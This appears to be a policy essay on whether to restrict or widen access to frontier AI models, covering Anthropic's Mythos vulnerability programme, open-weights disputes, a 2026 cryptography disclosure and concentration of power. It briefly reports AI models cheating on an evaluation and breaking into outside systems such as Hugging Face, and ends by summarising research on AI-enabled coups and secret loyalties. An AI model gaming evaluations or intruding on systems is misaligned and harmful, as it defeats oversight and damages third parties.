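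Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which depends largely on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and paid outside security firms to check Mythos Preview's findings. By May they had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and confirmed the severity of 1,094. The table shows what happened to findings of all severities. Its figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as recorded in May (Coopersmith, 2026) and updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

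| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of m. If all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have repaired 39% of those flaws by 2 November, 164 days later. At that pace, repairing half would take about 227 days. Some of the patches were surely for later reports, which would make the true pace slower. It would be faster if many reports were mistaken or if Anthropic missed unannounced patches. On this evidence, open-source projects look more like the slow case in the illustration than the fast one.

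Anthropic's statement that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average seems inconsistent with this, but the average probably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, not those still waiting. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

VulnCheck found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Both numbers are small compared with the 5,087 reports. Garrity (2026) had noted the same discrepancy in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly.

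Garrity also found that the flaws were less serious than Claude's ratings suggested. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings, their total of 10,000 may be inflated too. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can opt into, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of the first 34 published reports to the project were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. They had yet to assess the other nine.

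Slow checking is also risky, because attackers might find the flaws before maintainers fix them. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it, which suggests that other researchers can find the same flaws in the meantime.

Defenders can also use a head start to block access to unnecessarily exposed code, instead of repairing flaws one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an October project in which Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source programs. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. OpenSSH's maintainers closed the route in version 10.6, so an attacker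 who has not logged in can no longer exploit any flaw in those lines, including undiscovered ones. This approach suits a short head start because one change can deal with many unknown flaws, though it still takes maintainers' time.

### Can the restriction last long enough?

Admitting more defenders speeds up repair, but it also gives the developer more accounts to guard. Suppose each participant has a 0.2% chance of leaking access during the head start, and leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n participants is then 1 − 0.998^n. That is about 10% with 50 participants, roughly Glasswing's size before its June expansion, and 33% with 200, roughly its size afterward.

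The higher chance of a leak has to be weighed against the extra repairs. Suppose a leak ends the head start after 60 of its 120 days, and that participants repair half of their remaining flaws every 60 days. They will have repaired 50% of their flaws if there is a leak and 75% if there is none. Allowing for the chance of a leak, the expected share of flaws repaired is about 73% with 50 participants and 67% with 200. Expansion therefore lowers the original members' expected share by six percentage points and gives 150 more organisations a head start.

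On these assumptions, widening access is worthwhile, but the result depends heavily on who joins. If later members are less careful and the average chance of a leak rises to 1% per participant, the chance of at least one leak among 200 participants is 87%. If better security lowers the average to 0.05%, the overall chance returns to about 10%. This is a stronger reason to check applicants' security, as Anthropic does, than to limit their number.

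Unauthorised users have reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. Such an incident shortens defenders' head start more if the model's weights are stolen than if an account is, because a developer can close the account but cannot recall the weights. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

### Do the repairs reach everyone else?

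A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch instead, so users have time to install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic notes that the fix may not be widely installed at that point.

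Suppose the maker of the hospital's image program releases a repair on day 60 of a 120-day head start, but the hospital doesn't install it until day 150. For the last 30 days, the hospital is exposed to attackers who now have an equivalent model. The repair also helps those attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the mistake. A programme that produces thousands of repairs can therefore leave slow updaters worse off for a while. Anthropic acknowledged in May that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching brings new risks.

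Large software suppliers that update their customers' machines automatically can avoid most of this delay, which supports Anthropic's decision to favour them. The benefit is smallest for organisations that run old equipment, write their own programs or cannot take systems offline to update them. Anthropic recommends that these organisations take precautions that do not depend on any particular patch, such as stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication, and logs detailed enough to reveal an intruder. They can do this without access to Mythos, but they need staff and money, which a head start does not provide.

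### Does the argument carry over to biology?

Part of the argument for giving defenders a head start in cybersecurity also applies to biology and chemistry. AI models could plausibly help attackers in these fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. These results cover knowledge and planning, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. It is less clear how soon open models will catch up, because AISI said its cyber results should not be used to infer anything about other fields.

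The comparison between software and biology fails because biological defences take much longer to put in place. A programmer can correct a missing length check in an afternoon and send the fix to every customer. A new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery, and a system for detecting outbreaks needs laboratories and trained staff. If half of the remaining work were completed every 1,000 days, a head start of 120 days would cover only 8% of it. Even that figure overstates the benefit, since a half-finished vaccine programme protects nobody, whereas each software repair closes a hole without waiting for the rest.

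Toner's suggestions for biology therefore rely less on giving defenders a better model. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. A government can start all three before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker would choose, and can do the first two with little or no help from AI. She thought the time to do this work had already come by 2025, because people could by then foresee that models would help novices make known pathogens.

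A few months of exclusive access therefore help defenders much less in biology than in software. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous biological capability from attackers until defences are ready may have to restrict it for years, while models with the same capability become cheaper to build. The longer the restriction lasts, the more it harms legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder bioterrorists, but also students and scientists trying to combat disease.

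## Would wider access be safer or more dangerous?

Restricting access to a capability on safety grounds would be a mistake if the people excluded would prevent more harm with it than attackers would cause. Supporters of diffusion believe this is true, at least for cybersecurity. The answer may depend on whether a developer gives more people access to a hosted model or publishes the weights.

### Marginal risk

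Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating the marginal risk of open weights, using closed models and older tools such as web search as the baseline. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
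3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The method does not always favour release. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable one from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person.

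The cyber result dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models. The table applies the same steps to two hypothetical releases of model weights, each for a model that matches the best closed models of late 2026.

| Step | Breaking into a hospital's network | Making a known pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal group of modest skill runs the model without safeguards | Someone with some training in biology follows the model's guidance |
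| Existing risk | Attackers have automated testing tools, weaker open models and closed models that they can try to misuse | Much of the information is online, but attacks have been rare |
| Existing defences | Layered protection, updates and rewards for reporting flaws, often weak at small organisations | Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Evidence of added risk | AISI's December test, which GPT-6 Astra passed and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed | AISI found models better than PhD-level experts at planning and troubleshooting experiments |
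| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the model too, but many repairs are slow | Screening of DNA orders can start early; vaccines take much longer |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools than attackers | Laboratory skill still stops most people |

In the cyber case, the marginal risk depends on what attackers can already use. Those who now rely on open models would gain a great deal, since Kimi K3, a leading open model, was far behind the best American models at writing exploits. Others can already get around a closed model's safeguards, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. These attackers would gain less. The added risk would also be temporary, because open models have trailed closed ones by only months.

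The low 2024 estimate of marginal risk assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, although people often cite marginal risk to argue against restricting models. Publishing a model after defenders have used it for a while fits that assumption much better than publishing the most capable model on its first day.

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Models have improved so much since then that those studies are weak evidence about current ones, and AISI's newer results do not cover practical laboratory skill. The probability of a biological attack is therefore harder to estimate than that of a cyberattack, and the possible harm is far larger.

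Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. It can also mislead when developers release models one after another. If every new model is slightly better than the last open one, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. Also comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed earlier date would reveal this growth.

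### More people looking for flaws

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues for diffusion with a thought experiment. He argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, they would use it to secure every system, and the world would be safer than it is today.

The thought experiment leaves out every case between access for one user and access for everyone. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same tools, the attackers may gain at first and the defenders later. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, which attackers and defenders search for independently with equally good tools, each side finding a share p. If defenders repair a share r of the flaws they found before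 an attack happens, attackers can still use 100 × p × (1 − r × p) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. Mozilla's repair of Firefox resembles the middle column. Much open-source software looks worse than the right-hand column, since only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported are known to be patched. The same model release could therefore make a browser safer and a neglected library more dangerous.

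The illustration is too pessimistic in one way, because two sides using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whichever side starts first. Zuckerberg adds that defenders will have more computing power and so can get more out of the same model. That is true of a large bank facing a small gang, but the regional hospital may have less computing power than its attackers.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked a similar question about publishing research. Disclosure tends to favour defence when attackers would probably have learned the information anyway, defenders can use it to develop a fix, and the fix is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, which helps explain why security researchers publish them. Shevlane and Dafoe cautioned against applying that custom to AI research in general. The hospital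 can install a patch that adds a missing length check, but no patch can stop a receptionist from believing a convincing imitation of the director's voice.

Restricting access can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, Hugging Face reportedly defended itself with a Chinese open model because the safeguards on closed models blocked the work. Verifying defenders in advance would partly solve this problem, but an organisation that has just discovered an intruder cannot wait two days for approval. A capable model on its own machines would help, even if the best closed model were better.

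### Scrutiny and single points of failure

Publishing weights also lets outsiders test a developer's claims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teams, which imitate attackers, can use the same tools as real attackers. Developers regularly retire closed models, which Kapoor and colleagues say prevents other researchers from repeating experiments.

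But a developer could instead give the weights to a few independent laboratories under secure conditions. These laboratories could find many of the faults that public release would expose, without giving criminals the capability. The need for scrutiny therefore strongly supports giving outside critics access, but it supports publishing the weights of a dangerous model somewhat less.

Diffusion could also reduce society's dependence on a few systems. Kapoor and colleagues point to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that created huge security risks because so many computers relied on similar designs. Closed developers can also have accidents. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

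But openness does not guarantee variety. If thousands of products use the same few open models, they share their flaws. Tse and colleagues observe that the developer of an open model cannot make anyone install a correction. The host of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once. A hospital is better protected if it has a second, different model to fall back on, whether or not that model's weights are public.

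### Resilience or denial

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that safety should depend on keeping models away from people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures based on fears of uncontrollable AI would make things worse. Narayanan's slides of the same title summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure for governments: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defences need, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people remain in control of it.

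Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. If one company leaks a model, nonproliferation has failed, but a hospital's backups still work. They attribute governments' low investment in resilience to two causes: intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing many parts of society, and the US federal government struggles with ordinary policymaking.

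That explanation shows a weakness in their advice. Weights reach the public on a single day, but replacing a hospital's old equipment can take years. If governments are slow to prepare, promoting diffusion in the meantime leaves people exposed. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) takes the intermediate view that the spread of AI probably would not destroy civilisation, but that societies rushing into it without safeguards or resilience might endanger themselves.

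The case for denying access starts from an analogy with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Toner answered, notes that rival powers cooperated to keep fissile material from terrorists. AI also depends on a physical input, computer chips. Most of the computing power is in large data centres, where states can try to control who uses the chips.

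*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* replies that the nuclear comparison suits huge centralised projects better than cheap models that spread widely. It quotes Jack Clark's view that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years. Denying access is therefore most likely to work for the newest and most expensive models, and only during what Toner called the adaptation buffer.

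### What cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. This asymmetry is central to the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, together with Z.AI, even though Z.AI publishes the weights of its own GLM models. An attacker who removes the safeguards from an open model can share the altered copy with people who don't know how to remove them. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on harmless data. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models.

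They also point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This barrier protects the public less as computing gets cheaper.

A developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake, so it has reason to wait if testing could change its decision. If it waits six months and finds the model harmless, the public has lost six months of use. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since someone may die in an attack that an outsider with access to the model would have prevented. The delay achieves very little if nobody is running tests or preparing defences.

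In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes the worry much further. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example is "easy nukes", a world in which individuals could make nuclear weapons from ordinary materials. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals, global governance is weak, and people have very different motives.

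Suppose that ten million people can use a model, that one in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and that each of those ten has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. Well-meaning users reduce that chance only if they build defences that work. Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is weakest here, because a would-be mass murderer may not care about retaliation or competition.

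Bostrom's argument is conditional and does not show that any current model is a black ball. A future biological capability might fit the description better than most cyber capabilities, whose damage people can often repair. Restricting access to models would not by itself make a vulnerable world safe. Bostrom thinks safety would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, which have serious dangers of their own.

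### When one release is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem in which several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, so the one who most overestimates its benefits decides for everybody.

Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and publishing the weights would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers it rises to 65%. If the five agreed to follow the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 1%.

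Real developers read the same research and share blind spots, so their mistakes are not independent. This makes a lone mistaken release less likely than the example suggests, but it also makes the majority less reliable. A similar problem arises when any one body can block a release, because beneficial models may then be withheld. If each of five regulators independently has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a beneficial model, the public loses it 41% of the time. The curse is therefore an argument for deciding together, which could lead to more openness or less.

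### The dispute of 2026

In June, after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, called the shutdown reckless. He argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that comparable capabilities were becoming available elsewhere, so the order took a tool from defenders without removing the danger. More than 80 security leaders had made a similar objection. Krikorian also believed that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and are better coordinated.

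Krikorian conceded that a ban can gain time and the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws. Wider access helps only where somebody has that capacity. His best evidence, Mozilla's repair of Firefox, came from a restricted programme, so it shows how much a capable defender can gain but not what would happen if attackers had Mythos too. He was defending access to hosted models, which does not require publishing their weights.

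The dispute over weights followed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), whose 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

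Many organisations with early access to Mythos also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models. Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners if Amazon's signature counts for its cloud business. OpenAI and Google signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models only days before, though OpenAI said it wanted a national framework for evaluating models rather than less openness.

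Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and tighter controls on chips and industrial-scale distillation. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years.

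Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that Zuckerberg's essay followed on 10 August, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. On biology, he noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, and he favoured controlling physical materials over restricting knowledge. Although he is a leading advocate of wide access, he also proposed giving the government a head start, with unfinished versions of new models that it could use to secure critical systems before release.

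Every party also had a commercial interest in its position.

| Party | Position on safety | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open models strengthen defenders | Sells the chips that run them |
| Microsoft | Signed the letter | Sells cloud computing for open and closed models |
| Meta | Wide distribution keeps power in balance | Earns from advertising, so free models cost it little and undercut rivals |
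| Mozilla | Defenders need capable models | Used Mythos to secure its own browser |
| Google | Signed the letter | Sells closed Gemini models and publishes open Gemma ones |
| OpenAI | Supports open models within a national framework | Sells closed models and may want to avoid government control over releases |
| Anthropic | Test all sufficiently capable models | Sells closed models, which a ban on open rivals would protect |

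These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond what each party says, but they do not refute its arguments. Concessions deserve more weight. For example, the signatories admit that nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released, and Amodei admits that a ban would shield American companies from competition.

The two sides were closer than their quarrel suggested, since the signatories did not ask Anthropic to publish Mythos and Amodei did not ask for a ban. They disagreed more about when to act. The signatories called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Zuckerberg would change his approach to biology if harmful examples appeared. But if published weights cause the harm, it is too late to withdraw them. Amodei's demand for tests before release is more convincing on this point, although he offered no measurements to show that attackers would gain more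 than defenders.

### When is each side right?

In cybersecurity, whether wider access is safer depends a lot on how fast fixes reach the people using the software. Wider access is likely to reduce harm where a supplier can fix most of the flaws its defenders find and update every customer automatically, but likely to increase harm where nobody maintains the software or a hospital cannot take its equipment offline to update it.

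The availability of substitutes matters just as much. Restricting a model mostly hinders defenders if attackers can already use an equivalent one, as Krikorian argued. But if the model would give attackers a capability that no other model offers, delaying wider access helps even slow defenders, provided they use the extra time.

Where people can undo the harm, it is reasonable to widen access in stages and learn from mistakes. A company can reset stolen passwords and restore damaged files, though a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital may kill patients. A pandemic does not allow this kind of trial and error. The evidence therefore supports offering hosted models to many more defenders sooner than it supports publishing the weights, and publishing a model that finds software flaws sooner than one that could guide somebody through making a pathogen.

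## What harm can concentrated access do, even in careful hands?

Delaying wider access to a model can be right for the public, but it can also give a large advantage to whoever holds the model in the meantime, and this can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. The holder can build products that others cannot, and may learn of discoveries that affect people's savings before those people do. Organisations that depend on the model have a reason to do what the holder wants, and researchers who need it have a reason to keep their criticism to themselves.

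### Earlier use

A firm with early access to a model can keep its commercial lead after the restriction ends. Suppose two security firms compete for hospitals' business and only one has a restricted model, which lets its staff test twice as many systems a month. When its rival gets the model six months later, both firms work equally fast, but the first keeps the extra customers and experience it has gained. Anthropic accepts recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw as evidence of competence, so that experience may also help the firm qualify for the next restricted model.

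Something similar may have happened in finance in April 2026. American banks were testing Mythos Preview in the week of its release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Gizmodo, citing The Information, wrote that cryptocurrency firms were trying hard to get the model because they feared what it might do to cryptography. Anthropic could reasonably put banks first, since more people depend on them. But a cryptocurrency exchange competes with banks for some of the same money and could not buy the same protection at any price.

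Early knowledge of the rules can be an advantage too. In August, the Trump administration told a handful of technology firms about its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models and said it would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that other firms might not take part because they knew too little about the reviews.

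The developer gets the longest lead because its staff can use a model before any partner does. It can use the model in its own research and so build the next one sooner.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Much of the internet relies on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Both depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and impractical in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is not. A mathematical shortcut for the hard direction would be worse than an ordinary software flaw, because it could weaken every product that uses the method and no single supplier could repair it. The remedy is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for it.

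*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. According to LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further research to small specialist teams working closely with the agency.

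The public part took less than a week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. According to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), it had first shown the work to the government and to outside cryptographers, who found that the attack it described needed far more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic said the result had no practical effect on today's security.

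On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. The NSA issued this warning jointly with the Office of the National Cyber Director and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the US government's advice to change systems quickly. Many people wondered whether the warning concerned Anthropic's lattice paper. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that it did not and acknowledged that their unreleased models had found other weaknesses.

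The table compares what each party told the public. It draws on *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (TechSpot, 2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), and the two companies' joint statement, which OpenAI published.

| Speaker and date | What they said about the discovery | What they said about the danger |
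|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies, 2 December | It affects some encryption in current use | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NSA guidance, 2 December | Did not describe any method as broken or weakened | Operators of national security systems should speed up the change immediately |
| Eight companies, 2 December | Nothing specific | Everyone should change as soon as possible |
| Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, after the companies' statement | "we were briefed on something" | "it's a big deal" |
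| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 3 December | New, valid, and about algorithms in current use | No immediate threat |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | Weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption | Not an immediate threat to the public |

These statements are compatible, but they would leave a hospital's security manager with very different impressions. The US agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which still allows for an immediate threat to a few targets. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a broader reassurance. Prince, by contrast, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Yet the NSA's guidance suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, which would be strange advice if the agency expected all RSA to fail soon.

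OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported.

### What the market did

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who may spend a coin. Its price fell about 18%, from above $59,000 on Wednesday afternoon to $48,260 on Friday afternoon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). Digital tokens together lost roughly $170 billion in value in the 24 hours to Thursday afternoon, Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade* reported. Several AI stocks rose that day, including Anthropic's.

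Company shares fell too. LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, reported drops of 13% for Strategy, the largest corporate owner of bitcoin, and about 8% for both the exchange Coinbase and Circle, which issues a digital dollar. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose, according to Newcomer's *Cybersecurity Fears & the Jensen Huang Scandal Make for a Volatile Week*.

Someone who expected the warning could have profited whether or not the fear was justified. A trader who borrowed and sold 100 bitcoins at $59,000 on Wednesday, then bought them back at Friday's price, would have made about $1.07 million before costs. The size of the fall is a poor measure of the danger, however. Trading platforms automatically closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money (International Business Times UK, *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low*), mostly bets on rising prices, which deepened the decline.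 There was also no evidence that anyone had broken bitcoin's encryption.

There is no evidence that anyone with early knowledge traded on it. The most suspicious-looking event was the transfer on the Wednesday of 200 bitcoins, worth over $10 million, from four wallets untouched for 17 years. But Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, noted that the coins went to a more modern wallet, which suggests a longtime owner looking for better security. Even the AI companies may not have known the exact date in advance, since VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than they expected.

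The harm can occur without a crime, though. An executive who hears about the problem privately and then decides not to buy bitcoin leaves no trade to investigate. Whoever sells on Wednesday morning knows more than whoever buys, even if the seller acts in good faith. Company shares come under rules on selective disclosure, but bitcoin has no company that could make an announcement to all its owners.

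Coinbase's position that week shows the disadvantage of relying on public information. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's lattice paper but before the NSA's warning, Coinbase assured customers that the research did not break bitcoin or affect the signatures it uses. That was a fair description of the published paper. By Thursday morning, Coinbase's chief executive had declared an internal "Code Red" to speed up the company's change of encryption. If nobody had briefed Coinbase, it had based its reassurance on the only discovery it knew about.

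### Was the secrecy justified?

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A browser maker can repair a flaw and release the new version in days, but replacing encryption means changing websites, bank systems, hospital equipment and the software that signs updates. A published shortcut would help attackers against everyone who had not yet made those changes. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the work, and he judged the episode smart, proactive governance.

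OpenAI and Anthropic defended both continuing to test for such weaknesses and keeping the results secret. Defenders gain time if someone friendly finds a weakness first, and people come to trust encryption when repeated attempts to break it fail. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, pausing as the NSA requested could have left defenders knowing less while a rival's models caught up. Limiting the work to a few teams close to the agency would also have concentrated the knowledge further.

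Secrecy about the existence of a problem is harder to defend than secrecy about methods. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a hospital sends patients' records under weak encryption in September, changing its systems in December doesn't protect the copies an adversary has already stored. If the labs had found the weaknesses before the end of the summer, outsiders went at least ten weeks without a warning. Many would have been planning around the deadlines in a June executive order, which gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to change their most important systems and until 2035 to change the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

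The government could perhaps have issued its December advice earlier, since it revealed no methods. But officials needed time to check the discovery, and a sudden warning reveals that somebody has found something. Such a warning may also alarm people without telling them what to do, as Prince's posts did. Whether the delay was too long depends on dates the companies have withheld. Those dates might help a rival estimate how quickly models make such discoveries, but an outside body could examine them in confidence.

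### Power over those who depend on the holder

The briefings of 2026 mostly went to American companies, though the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Governments that were not briefed had to rely on what Washington chose to publish. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warned that dependence on the United States more broadly could lead other countries to turn to Chinese models. After the June US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it argued, they could see that the United States might withhold American models at will.

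The holder can gain influence this way without threatening anyone. If a country's banks rely on a foreign company's model to find flaws, the country's ministers have a reason to avoid quarrelling with that company or its government. They may drop a tax or soften a regulation without being asked. The Stimson Center conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but feared that less friendly companies could exploit the precedent.

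*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegally. People who seize power this way have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of those people can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group would need far fewer helpers. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might staff the government or army with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer's leaders might build secret loyalties into systems that others then use. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design.

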